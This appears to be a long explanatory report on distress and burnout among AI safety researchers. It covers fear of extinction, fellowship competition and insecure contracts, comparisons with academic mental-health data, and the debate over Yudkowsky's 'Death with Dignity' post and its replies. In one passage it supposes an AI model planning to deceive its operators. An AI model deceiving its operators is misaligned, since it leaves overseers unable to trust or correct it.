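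These accounts may exaggerate how isolated people in the field are. The coach acknowledges that they have a professional interest in the problem and hear mostly from people who already wanted to talk. At least one LessWrong user found people outside the field surprisingly receptive to a down-to-earth explanation of the risk. Most of the accounts date from before September 2026, when public attention to extinction risk surged. A researcher's parents are now more likely to have heard of the danger, even if they don't believe in it.

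### Grief

When Hutchinson thinks about AI risk in the abstract, the loss of everything of value that could exist over trillions of years seems worst to her, but she mostly feels fear that her son won't reach adulthood. Reading the *AI 2027* scenario left her in tears. A friend compares living with AI risk to walking across an extremely high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo is overwhelming. Hutchinson recognises the feeling and limits how long she looks down, because she worries that staring too hard at the future would break her.

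Others grieve for a life they had planned. In *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), Jurkovic looks at his only pair of winter boots and thinks he will probably never buy another. He believes AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, so his expected lifespan is far longer than it would be without AI. This doesn't console him much. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one, and raising simulated children in a utopia wouldn't feel the same to him.

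Readers disputed whether Jurkovic had lost that chance. One thought he had a better than 90% chance of raising children in a fairly normal way, but she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%. Another reader pointed out that around half of children used to die before the age of 15, and people had families anyway. Jurkovic's forecast explains much of his grief, but people who accept the forecast could still disagree about whether a childhood that ends in catastrophe is worth having. One reader said they would prefer to have been born even if their parents had known they would die at ten.

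People also grieve for themselves. *Today might be my last birthday* marks its author's twenty-sixth birthday, in 2026. The author's mother had called with wishes for good health, maybe children, and for AI not to win. The loss can seem even greater to people who, like the person who wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, had hoped technology would let them live for thousands of years.

Mourning usually begins after a loss, and the bereaved slowly get used to life without the person who died. Someone who mourns a future that AI might take away doesn't know whether the loss will happen. Accepting the loss would feel like giving up on the future, but setting the grief aside would feel like denying the danger. New forecasts can also restart the mourning just as the person is getting used to the old ones.

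Still, believing in catastrophe doesn't have to mean permanent distress, because some people adapt. One of Hutchinson's friends was depressed for a couple of months after AI advanced faster than expected, while coming to terms with a more dangerous world. A LessWrong user who concluded in April 2022 that humanity would probably not survive still held that belief, but wrote that the knowledge had felt raw for about 18 months and then became an ordinary fact about the world.

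### Why weighing the evidence can fail

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people examine and change the thoughts and habits that sustain their distress. In one standard exercise, the client states a fear and lists the evidence for and against it. For example, a client whose friend hasn't answered a text may fear that the friend no longer likes them. After remembering that the friend called last week and is often slow to reply, the client sees the fear was exaggerated and feels better.

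The exercise brings relief when the client has overestimated the danger. Greenberg thinks it is the wrong approach for most people who worry about existential risk, because they have already thought hard about the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who suggests weighing the evidence again may seem to imply that they haven't done so properly. For someone who already spends hours comparing p(doom) estimates, the exercise could also become another round of checking.

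Even a large correction might not bring much comfort. A client persuaded by the exercise that the chance of extinction in the next decade is 10% rather than 30% would still believe they face a greater danger than most healthy young people ever do. Hutchinson took it hard when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal, and she isn't confident that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is as high as 99%. To make her fear of AI no worse than her distress at the diagnosis, a therapist would have to lower her estimate of the risk to about 1%, and few therapists know enough about AI to attempt this.

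Weighing the evidence may work better for newcomers. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* suggests that organisations help staff "anti-catastrophise", because several scenarios that frighten newcomers require many separate things to go wrong. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 3% chance of happening. A newcomer who vividly imagines the last step may not have calculated those odds. But there may be many other routes to catastrophe, so someone who understands the field needs to guide the exercise.

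A CBT therapist can also examine a client's other thoughts without challenging their p(doom). The client can test beliefs like "If I take Sunday off, people will die" and "I have to read every update", neither of which follows from a high chance of catastrophe. For depression, therapists often use behavioural activation, in which clients predict how much they will enjoy something they used to like, do it, and then compare the prediction with what happened. According to Greenberg, they usually enjoy the activities more than they expected. Behavioural activation can help even if the therapist and client never agree about AI.

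### Are anxious people drawn to the subject?

Some of this distress might have existed without AI, with some of the same people worrying about nuclear war instead. People who are prone to anxiety may be more likely to read about extinction, find the arguments convincing and choose to work on the problem. Greenberg says he has been a worrier all his life. The content writer was prone to existential anxiety before she had heard of p(doom), and the psychotherapist describes Bella as an anxious person.

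The psychotherapist reports seeing these problems far more often in AI safety clients than in others. The belief could be causing the distress, or the field could be attracting people who were already vulnerable. Working conditions could also explain the difference. One commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* suspects that much of the distress comes from ordinary pressures such as insecure jobs, and that people in the field blame the importance of their work because they find that explanation flattering.

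An anxious temperament alone doesn't easily explain a few accounts. One LessWrong user, who claims to be too calm if anything, has often worried about AI over many years. Another person in the community wrote that trying to help with AI safety made the world's misplaced priorities feel painful in a way that animal welfare and global poverty had not. This person's temperament was presumably the same throughout, so something about AI safety must have made the difference, though it could have been a lack of support from other people rather than fear of extinction. Most plausibly, believing in catastrophe distresses many kinds of people, but anxious people the most.

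Testing whether AI safety attracts anxious people, makes people anxious, or both would require measuring people's anxiety before they become involved and again afterwards. An introductory course with too many qualified applicants could choose among them by lottery. Suppose 30% of applicants report high anxiety at the start, compared with 20% of similar students who did not apply. A year later, the figure is 45% among applicants who got a place and 33% among those who didn't. The 10-point difference at the start would suggest that the subject attracts anxious people, and the 12-point difference a year later would suggest that the course made some participants more anxious.

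Even that experiment would not show whether the belief or the competition for jobs was responsible. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people every month about their p(doom), timelines, working conditions and mood. If anxiety usually rose after timelines shortened, the belief would probably be causing it. If anxiety rose first, it might be making people's forecasts gloomier.

Sudden public news would best test whether short timelines cause lasting distress, because it can change many people's beliefs at once for reasons unrelated to their moods. When the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, some readers had to bring their own timelines forward by years, while others already expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If short timelines do cause lasting distress, the first group's anxiety should have risen relative to the second's, and the difference should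 have lasted for months. A difference that vanished within a week would suggest only that the news was a shock.

No study of this kind seems to exist for AI safety. *Knowing too much alone*, written by a coach who knew of none, relies on research about climate scientists. Some researchers describe climate scientists' distress as "pre-traumatic stress", a term first used for soldiers awaiting deployment. But climate scientists also chose their field, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their distress began before they entered it.

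## How working conditions produce burnout

Many doctoral students in biology and chemistry are anxious, depressed or exhausted, though few expect their field to cause a catastrophe. AI safety resembles academic research in ways that could cause the same distress. Contracts are short, and people have to compete for a new place every few months. Work spreads into evenings and friendships, and colleagues admire those who work the longest. If these conditions cause most of the burnout, a two-year contract might help a researcher more than coming to believe that an AI catastrophe is less likely.

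### From application to permanent post

Most people who apply for an AI safety fellowship don't get a place. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers, a rate of 5.5% (MATS, 2026). Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, reports a rate of about 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and says that rates below 5% are very common.

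An applicant's chances aren't independent from one application to the next, because the same strengths and weaknesses go into each. If they were independent, at 3.5% each, ten applications would give a 30% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.965¹⁰), and about 20 would give even odds. One discouraged applicant replied to Pivotal that a few candidates probably have a very good chance while most have almost none. Suppose a tenth of applicants have a 30% chance each time. For the average to be 3.5%, the rest must have about 0.6%, and ten applications would give them roughly a 5% chance of an offer. Applicants can't easily tell which group they are in, especially since many programmes reject people without feedback.

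Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one applicant's account of spending 22 hours on MATS alone without getting an offer: 4 hours on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The further applicants get before being rejected, the more time they usually lose. In summer 2026 about 600 people reached the last stage, and roughly 420 of them got neither an offer nor a place on the waiting list.

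A rejection is weak evidence about a person's ability, though it is easy to take it as a verdict. MATS compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Depending on the cohort, the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on the coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how well fellows did. Only accepted applicants received ratings, so applications may distinguish better among the whole pool than these figures suggest. Still, MATS calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", and some of the people it turned down would probably have done as well as some it accepted.

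Successful applicants soon have to compete again because the programmes are short. The next MATS programme runs for 12 weeks, from January to April 2027, and pays $6,400 a month, an annual rate of about $77,000, plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS. The fellowship announced by OpenAI (2026) lasts just under five months.

About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them 9 to 15 months in all. In 2024, fellows had to secure an outside grant before starting the extension, and only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety. MATS followed one group of 18 fellows beyond the extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Because the group was so small, the true unemployment rate for such fellows could plausibly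 be anywhere from 6% to 39%.

Organisations devoted to AI safety added about 230 full-time staff a year between 2022 and 2025. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are expected to graduate in 2026, which at that rate of hiring would be roughly nine to eleven for each new job. This ratio overstates the competition, because some fellows are students or already have jobs, some people do more than one fellowship, and existing staff leave vacancies behind. But even if the field were adding jobs three times as fast, there would be about three graduates for each new job.

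In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore prefer people who can already work independently, which junior researchers usually learn to do under a supervisor. AI is making this worse by taking over some of the work juniors used to do. The shortage probably strains senior staff too, since the few people who can mentor also have their own research to finish and applications to read.

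Entering AI safety can be hard even for experienced professionals. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy. They called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

Some people respond to the shortage of jobs by doing another fellowship. *Where do AI safety fellows go* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 11.1% had done another one afterwards. The figure was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, both research fellowships. A reader compared this to students doing several internships before graduating, which seems fair for people in their early twenties, but repeating fellowships is harder for a 35-year-old with a mortgage.

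The same analysis found that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but described that result as preliminary. The analysis covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list an old fellowship. The 80% figure also doesn't measure job security, because someone on a third temporary grant counts as still working in the field.

### Status and long hours

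Long hours can earn someone status partly because colleagues see right away who stays late, while it may take years to learn whether a research idea was any good. The community member who wrote an EA Forum post about Greenberg's results thought AI safety should reward "hardcoreness" less.

Competition for jobs makes overwork worse. Suppose four equally able fellows want one post. If they all work 40 hours a week, each has a 25% chance of getting it. One of them starts working 55 hours to improve their odds, and the other three do the same to keep up. Each fellow again has a 25% chance, but now has 15 fewer hours a week for everything else and would lower their odds by cutting back alone.

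The need to impress the next employer also affects what fellows work on. One MATS mentor wrote that fellows do more for their careers by producing results that others can easily recognise, even when their mentors want them to spend their time thinking. A fellow with 12 weeks to produce such results has little time to make up for a failed experiment or a week of flu.

Programmes that provide housing and meals save fellows a lot of time and money, but they can also have fellows living and eating with the people they are competing against. A researcher whose friends, housemates and future referees all work in AI safety may never have an evening completely free of work, even if nobody asks them to work late.

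There is little evidence that people work long hours for status. Nobody seems to have measured whether people in AI safety who work longer hours are more respected, and the guilt about rest described earlier could make people work just as long when nobody is watching. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking people how much they worked in weeks when they were alone or had just got a permanent job. Those who mainly wanted to impress colleagues should have worked less in those weeks, while those who felt guilty about human extinction probably wouldn't have.

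### Far from the hubs

Much of AI safety's professional life takes place around San Francisco and London, and people elsewhere have fewer colleagues to compare themselves with. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, makataomu describes breaking into the field from a region with little access to its networks and recalls repeatedly treating signs of poor mental health as failures of discipline or productivity.

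This mistake can sustain itself. Someone who is exhausted gets less done, decides that they are lazy, and works longer to make up for it, which exhausts them further. A rejection without feedback can seem to confirm that they didn't try hard enough. In an office, a colleague might point out that everyone is tired this month, but someone working alone may never hear that. According to makataomu, people in some cultures also find it harder to recognise that they need help.

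The author's difficulties, which included suicidal thoughts, went back many years, so the job search was probably not their original cause. But the account suggests how a job search can delay help, because someone who believes they have a discipline problem looks for a better timetable instead of a doctor. The author also put off writing the post for about six months, partly because AI timelines seemed short.

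People far from the hubs also learn what is normal mostly from the internet. *EA is bad for mental health* argues that the EA Forum, LessWrong and similar sites foster extreme perspectives. A newcomer who knows the field only through these sites may think everyone in it works all weekend, because few people post about their time off.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that some applicants live in the wrong place for a programme or can't get a visa. These obstacles have nothing to do with ability or effort, but the applicants may receive the same rejection letter as everyone else and also conclude that they aren't good enough. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* warns that rejection can discourage applicants so much that they leave the field.

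### The comparison with academia

In 2026, readers of the EA Forum post about Greenberg's results argued about whether AI safety is unusually distressing. The first commenter, who doesn't work in the field, asked a chatbot for comparable figures on doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), and the rates looked broadly similar. The commenter concluded that AI safety might simply have recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, perfectionism and uncertain careers. If so, the field could use remedies that universities have already tested.

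A second commenter thought the similarity showed the opposite. Academia combines low pay with too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed despite better conditions, there must be another cause, and the obvious candidate is the prospect of catastrophe. This commenter also doubted that AI safety could learn much from academia, which has known about its mental health crisis for decades without solving it.

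A third comment disputed the claim about better conditions. It argued that a well-funded field can still employ people insecurely, and that there is a lot of temporary work in this one if you count fellows, grant-funded researchers and job-seekers. It also argued that although some fellowships pay well, many people entering AI safety have funding for only a few months, while postdocs usually have it for a year or more at a time. The comment concluded that similar rates are poor evidence that the danger contributes a lot to the distress, but not that it contributes little.

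A simple model shows where the second and third comments disagree. Suppose a group's distress is the sum of a part that any similar group would have, a part due to working conditions and a part due to the subject. Let *C* be the contribution of conditions in academia, *c* the contribution of conditions in AI safety, and *s* how much more distressing the subject of AI safety is than ordinary academic subjects. If the two groups are equally distressed, then *C* = *c* + *s*, so

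*s* = *C* − *c*.

The second commenter thinks conditions in AI safety are better, which makes *c* smaller than *C* and *s* positive. If conditions are equally bad, *s* is zero. If they are worse in AI safety, *s* is negative, which would mean the subject protects people, perhaps by giving them a sense of purpose.

Each side may be right about different people. The second commenter's description fits an engineer with a permanent job at an AI company, and the third commenter's fits someone on a second fellowship. No public census seems to show how many people are in each position, and Greenberg's published results don't separate the two groups.

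The two causes of distress may also interact. Losing out on a job can hurt more when the applicant saw it as a chance to help prevent extinction, and someone worried about next month's rent has less energy to cope with frightening news. If so, no one could say exactly what share of the distress comes from each cause. Better contracts would still help, and they could help people in AI safety more than people elsewhere.

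All these arguments depend on the two groups being equally distressed, which the figures can't establish because most of the academic studies used different questions from Greenberg's.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | A high rank among concerns doesn't show how bad the problem is |
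| Imposter syndrome | 60% | Of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% had frequent imposter thoughts and over 26% had intense ones | Greenberg's respondents ticked a box rather than answering a scale |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms | Greenberg's item included ordinary worry |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression | Someone can feel hopeless without clinical depression |
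| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely or very severely lonely | The Berlin figure leaves out milder loneliness and dates from the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns | Greenberg's figure includes people who only considered cutting back |

The imposter figures are also ambiguous. The most widely used scale for imposter feelings treats "frequent" and "intense" as separate categories. If the Australian figures do the same, the 42% and 26% add up to 68% of students with at least frequent imposter thoughts, more than in Greenberg's survey. If the 26% are part of the 42%, the total is only 42%, much lower than in Greenberg's survey.

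The 17% and 24% come from a meta-analysis by Satinsky and colleagues (2021). The commenter's note said it covered nine studies with 15,626 students. That is correct for anxiety, but the depression figure combines 16 studies with 23,469 students. The rates also varied greatly between studies, so neither average is a reliable benchmark for a single field. For anxiety, the commenter also listed a second academic figure of 39.3%, more than twice the 17%. Depending on which figure is used, AI safety could look either worse than academia or much the same.

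Greenberg's questionnaires for generalised anxiety disorder and major depression are closer to what the meta-analysis measured. If his roughly 80 respondents had shown symptoms at the same rates as PhD students, about 14 would have had clinically significant anxiety and about 19 clinically significant depression. Greenberg found very few people who appeared to have either disorder, so on this comparison people working on catastrophic risks look healthier than doctoral students. The comparison is rough, because "clinically significant symptoms" is a broader category than either disorder and Greenberg may have missed the people who were most ill. But it is the closest match available, and it does not support the idea that working in AI safety is unusually harmful to mental health.

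Academic studies are more useful for showing how research work can wear people down. Busch, Wiesenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the graduate mental health crisis in science*, surveyed 2,161 science graduate students at 142 US institutions. All of them reported anxiety, depression or both, so the results can't show how common these conditions are. The students said how often they encountered different aspects of research and how much each affected them. Harsh criticism and unreasonable expectations were among the most damaging. Failure, lack of structure, isolation and comparison with others also made symptoms worse, while progress and emotional support eased them.

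A fellow with 12 weeks to impress a mentor could face all of those stresses. Busch and colleagues also found that students without stable finances reported stronger harmful effects from research. This fits the third comment's emphasis on insecurity, though poorer students may face other pressures too. Compared with students with mild depression, those with severe depression had more than five times the odds of having considered leaving their programme.

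High rates of distress in AI safety don't show that fear of extinction is the cause, because academics in less frightening fields report plenty of distress too, though the fear may still be harmful. The comparison with climate scientists in *Knowing too much alone* doesn't isolate the effect of fear either, because many of them have both a frightening subject and an insecure academic job.

### How to separate the causes

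A better comparison would be between people who work on different subjects under the same conditions. Large AI companies employ both safety researchers and capability researchers, who try to make AI models more powerful. The two groups often have similar pay, contracts and offices, and they hear the same rumours. An outside organisation could ask both groups the same questions about burnout, sleep, hours and plans to leave.

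The survey would also need to ask about p(doom) and timelines, since a capability researcher can fear extinction and a safety researcher may not. Suppose 50% of safety researchers and 48% of capability researchers reported burnout. The subject might still matter if, in both groups, burnout were much more common among people with a high p(doom). If burnout were equally common at every p(doom), working conditions would be the more likely explanation.

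Such a survey would need about 390 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between burnout rates of 40% and 50%. It would need about 100 in each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%. Few companies have 390 safety researchers, so the organisers would probably have to survey several companies and compare colleagues within each one.

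People choose their own teams, so anxious people may prefer safety work. Some capability researchers may also feel guilty about what they build. A safety team might have less influence or computing power than other teams, which would make its working conditions worse in ways that aren't written in a contract.

A second study could compare people who have similar beliefs but different job security. When a funder ranks fellows for extension grants, those just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able and, on average, equally worried about AI, but only those above it can count on another 6 to 12 months of pay. If those below it were much more burnt out half a year later, insecurity would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to ask about p(doom) both before and after the decisions, because someone who is turned down may stop reading about AI and feel better for that reason.

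## How to face poor odds: the debate since 2022

In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that its main research programme was going badly. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) described "limited progress" on the directions it had started in 2017. On LessWrong, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* quoted the executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the work had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had enough money to skip its winter fundraiser, so funding wasn't the problem. Another push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, according to an employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, though the employee still thought it had been the right bet.

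By 2022, some of the people who had worried about AI the longest had no plan they believed in. In November 2021 Yudkowsky told other researchers that he saw no way to avert catastrophe through hard work alone. He said they could only prepare for a lucky surprise, and that preparing would probably look like "trying to die with more dignity". On 1 April 2022 he used the phrase in the title of a LessWrong post that announced it as MIRI's new strategy. People in AI safety have argued ever since about how someone who expects catastrophe should handle their fear.

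### Which parts were a joke

The post ends with an imaginary reader who asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and this answer were jokes. Yudkowsky meant the title to sound absurd, because a high p(doom) isn't a strategy. He had said much of the rest before.

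MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. About a year earlier, the same colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers, and the five who answered put the chance of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe, far more than the "0%" in the post.

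### The argument for dignity

Yudkowsky starts from the forecast that humanity will almost certainly fail. One of his examples was Chris Olah's research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. At best, he thought, it would let someone at DeepMind warn that a model might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know what to do about it, and managers would carry on because the warning was speculative and competitors were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he thought, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world about a year later.

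Most people in the field are less pessimistic, so they face a less desperate problem than the one Yudkowsky was trying to solve.

Yudkowsky next claims that people who work in order to win tend to give up or deceive themselves when winning looks nearly impossible. They give up because doubling a tiny chance still leaves a tiny chance. They deceive themselves by reasoning that if their plan can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it will. He thinks this kind of argument could justify one improbable assumption at most, and that people rarely stop at one. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real.

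He therefore proposed a goal that people can make progress on even if they expect to die. They should try to increase the log odds of humanity's survival, and he called each gain "dignity". If *p* is the probability of survival, its log odds, measured in bits, are

log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Each extra bit doubles the odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of about one bit. Raising it from 50% to about 67% changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which is also one bit, but adds about 17 percentage points instead of 1. The table below shows how much difference one bit makes from different starting points, assuming a world population of eight billion.

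| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 655 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 | 857 million |

Counting bits keeps people motivated because doubling the odds of survival counts the same however low they are. For a researcher who believes survival has a 1% chance, doubling that chance adds only one percentage point and leaves a 98% chance that everyone dies. Measured in bits, it achieves about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

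Bits also add up. Starting at 1%, seven projects worth one bit each, meaning that each doubled the odds, would bring the chance of survival to 56%. The first would add one percentage point and the last 17. Yudkowsky warned readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected a handful of useful projects, more bad news, and then the end.

Early work could still matter a lot if he was wrong about something. If there is a 5% chance that his view of AI is wrong in some fortunate way, and the chance of survival is 50% in that case but 1% otherwise, a project that adds one bit in either case raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.8 percentage points. Nearly half of that gain comes from the unlikely case. This is why he wanted people to prepare for good surprises in general instead of betting on a particular one.

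### Where dignity departs from expected value

For a single decision with known probabilities, counting bits and maximising the chance of survival lead to the same choice, since log odds rise whenever the probability does. They lead to different choices about how hard to work. A small gain in log odds adds about 25 times as much to the chance of survival at 50% as it does at 1%. Someone guided by expected value should therefore be willing to sacrifice much more at 50% than at 1%, while someone who counts bits would find the work equally worthwhile at either probability.

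Yudkowsky seems to have used expected value to decide how hard to work and log odds to decide how much pride to take in the work that remained. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, had deliberately burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

Averaging probabilities and averaging bits can also lead to different decisions about gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 2%, and a risky plan is equally likely to raise it to 5% or cut it to 0.5%. The average is 2.75%, so the plan is worth trying. But the plan would either gain 1.4 bits or lose 2.0, so someone who averaged bits would reject it. That would be a mistake if the numbers were right, but Yudkowsky would reply that they almost never are. He wrote that in a complicated and untested field, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has essentially no chance in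 real life, and that people who dismiss objections with "we're all doomed otherwise" usually do harm.

Yudkowsky also applied the idea of dignity to how people behave. He advised against wailing about doom in the streets, because it would make others associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. He said anyone who needed to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend. He equally opposed comforting lies, because people who discovered them wouldn't cooperate later if a real chance appeared. He saw no reason to abandon one's ethics for plans that would fail anyway.

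The explainer *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* defends changing the goal from survival to dignity instead of making the forecast more hopeful. It argues that people who talk themselves into hope start making bad predictions about AI, and then bad decisions, and that changing the goal distorts their decisions less. The new goal still carries some risk, because a person who cares about looking dignified could neglect useful work that looks foolish.

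### Readers whom the post hurt

Some readers found the post very upsetting. One said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on living with the idea that humanity was doomed. This reader guessed that the idea hurts 10–40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", but had no data. Another felt they were going crazy when they saw how many people had upvoted the post, and didn't expect it to make anyone happier or more productive.

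Others felt relieved. One commenter said that giving up the need to believe in success was like falling out of an illusion and noticing their feet on the ground, and that they found life there more joyful. A widely discussed reply used a swear word to reject the framing of helping humanity "die with dignity". Its author agreed that the right actions might be the same whatever one called them, but said that this goal felt like giving up and that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism".

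Yudkowsky had expected some people to react badly. He wrote that he had spent years trying not to panic anyone and that this hadn't worked. He also offered readers who didn't want to believe him a way out, reminding them that many serious people thought AI was decades away. His colleague at MIRI advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. That seems sensible, though a reader who burst into tears after trying one attitude may not want to try others.

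A climate activist replied to the first reader that so many people in their own movement had become too depressed to act that organisers came to see depression as a primary threat to the activism. The organisers set up task forces and training, and asked members which activities they found rewarding enough to continue for another decade. The activist said this was working, and that people didn't need optimism to find the kind of hope that makes them act.

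### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish answered within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he objected to the slogan. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He pictured someone peaceful who had stopped fighting, which he found demotivating.

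His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and play as if one of them will come. If two of the 30 cards left in the deck would win, the player knows that the next draw has only a 1 in 15 chance of being one of them, but prepares for it anyway. Ladish wanted people in AI safety to face the odds just as honestly while they looked for a way to win. Thinking about a glorious future helped him get up in the morning.

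Commenters replied that a *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows what could prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may therefore ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter worried that a hundred people who each pursued their own out would undermine one another. Another pointed out that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do net harm even if it led only a few people to act recklessly.

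Ladish conceded that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody would find one. He thought too few good plans were a bigger problem than too many dangerous ones. He told commenters that a leading alignment researcher had just reported being less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, and much less confident that his own slogan would suit most people.

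One commenter defended dignity as a practical guide for choosing between plans. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at about zero, people can't rank plans by that chance, but they may still sense which plan is more dignified and so choose the better one. The commenter recognised that this defence depends on whether the plans that feel more dignified also give better odds of survival. A brave public protest, for example, could feel more dignified than fixing an evaluation tool but do less to improve those odds.

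### Does a bad forecast require a bad mood?

In "Emotionally Confronting a Probably Doomed World", alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against the assumption that a sad forecast obliges people to be sad, which the other two had mostly left unquestioned. Scammell and DivineMango quote him asking where "the ideal-agency theorem" is that says he must be "downtrodden and glum". People who think they are living in a tragedy may act like characters in one, but Turner points out that they are not in a story and can assess the situation and do whatever makes them strongest and happiest.

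Turner is right that no feeling follows logically from a probability. A doctor can give a patient poor odds without crying, and may treat the patient better for it. But feelings don't usually depend on logic, so someone who lies awake at night may agree with him completely and still be unable to sleep. His argument is probably most helpful to people who feel calm but worry that they shouldn't. One LessWrong user, for example, was troubled by not being more upset about the end of the world, and had tried to visualise it to check whether they really believed in it.

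*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short post based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives fear a more limited role. It says that fear is useful only when it concerns something a person can change, and that after a bad update people should let it hurt and then go back to maximising expected value. According to the post, a new unit such as dignity is unnecessary because even a small chance of saving humanity is worth a huge amount. This approach is simpler than Yudkowsky's proposal, but it depends on people being motivated by expected value, and they often aren't.

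Some writers defend sadness about poor odds. Yudkowsky's older essay "Feeling Rational" argued that sadness can be a rational response to something terrible. On this view, someone who feels nothing about the likely death of everyone they love may not have taken it in. Turner could agree that such sadness is reasonable and still deny that it is required.

### Fear as a bodily state

Valentine, who has been part of the community around LessWrong since 2011, doubted that the fear was mainly about AI. In "Here's the exit", he argued that most discussion of AI risk on LessWrong works like an addiction. In his account, people carry a painful feeling in their bodies and distract themselves from it by thinking intensely about doom. The thinking never deals with the feeling, so they need to keep thinking. He advised people who were worn out to "land on earth and get sober", by which he meant giving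 up the distraction and facing the feeling.

Valentine also suggested a way to test whether a person's alarm matches reality. The body's emergency response prepares people to act within minutes. If someone is in that state and rushing around won't help, he says, they aren't perceiving reality accurately. Scammell and DivineMango quote him calling this state a "mental hallucination".

The test contains a good point that doesn't depend on the theory of addiction, which is that a racing heart doesn't help with a five-year research project. But a reaction can be useless even when the belief behind it is accurate. A patient who panics about a serious operation next month can't run away from it, but may still be right about the danger.

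Readers disagreed about whether Valentine's post described them. One said it matched how they used to live and would have been "tremendously good advice" for both their health and their work, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Others expected catastrophe but did not recognise themselves in the post. Several complained that Valentine had assumed everyone shared his experience, and said he would have been right if he had written "some people". Another found the theory impossible to refute, because any objection could count as a symptom of the addiction. One person, who already limited their exposure to the subject and agreed with much of the advice, felt awful and helpless after skimming the post.

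The most useful criticism was about timing. Valentine seemed to want people to stop, heal and only then return to work. Commenters answered that people have always done good work while still coming to terms with their emotions, and that some get as stuck in healing old wounds as others do in worrying about AI. Valentine replied that he didn't expect anyone to heal completely first, but he did think there was basically no point in working on AI risk until one had dissolved this particular pattern, or could at least notice it and stop it from taking over.

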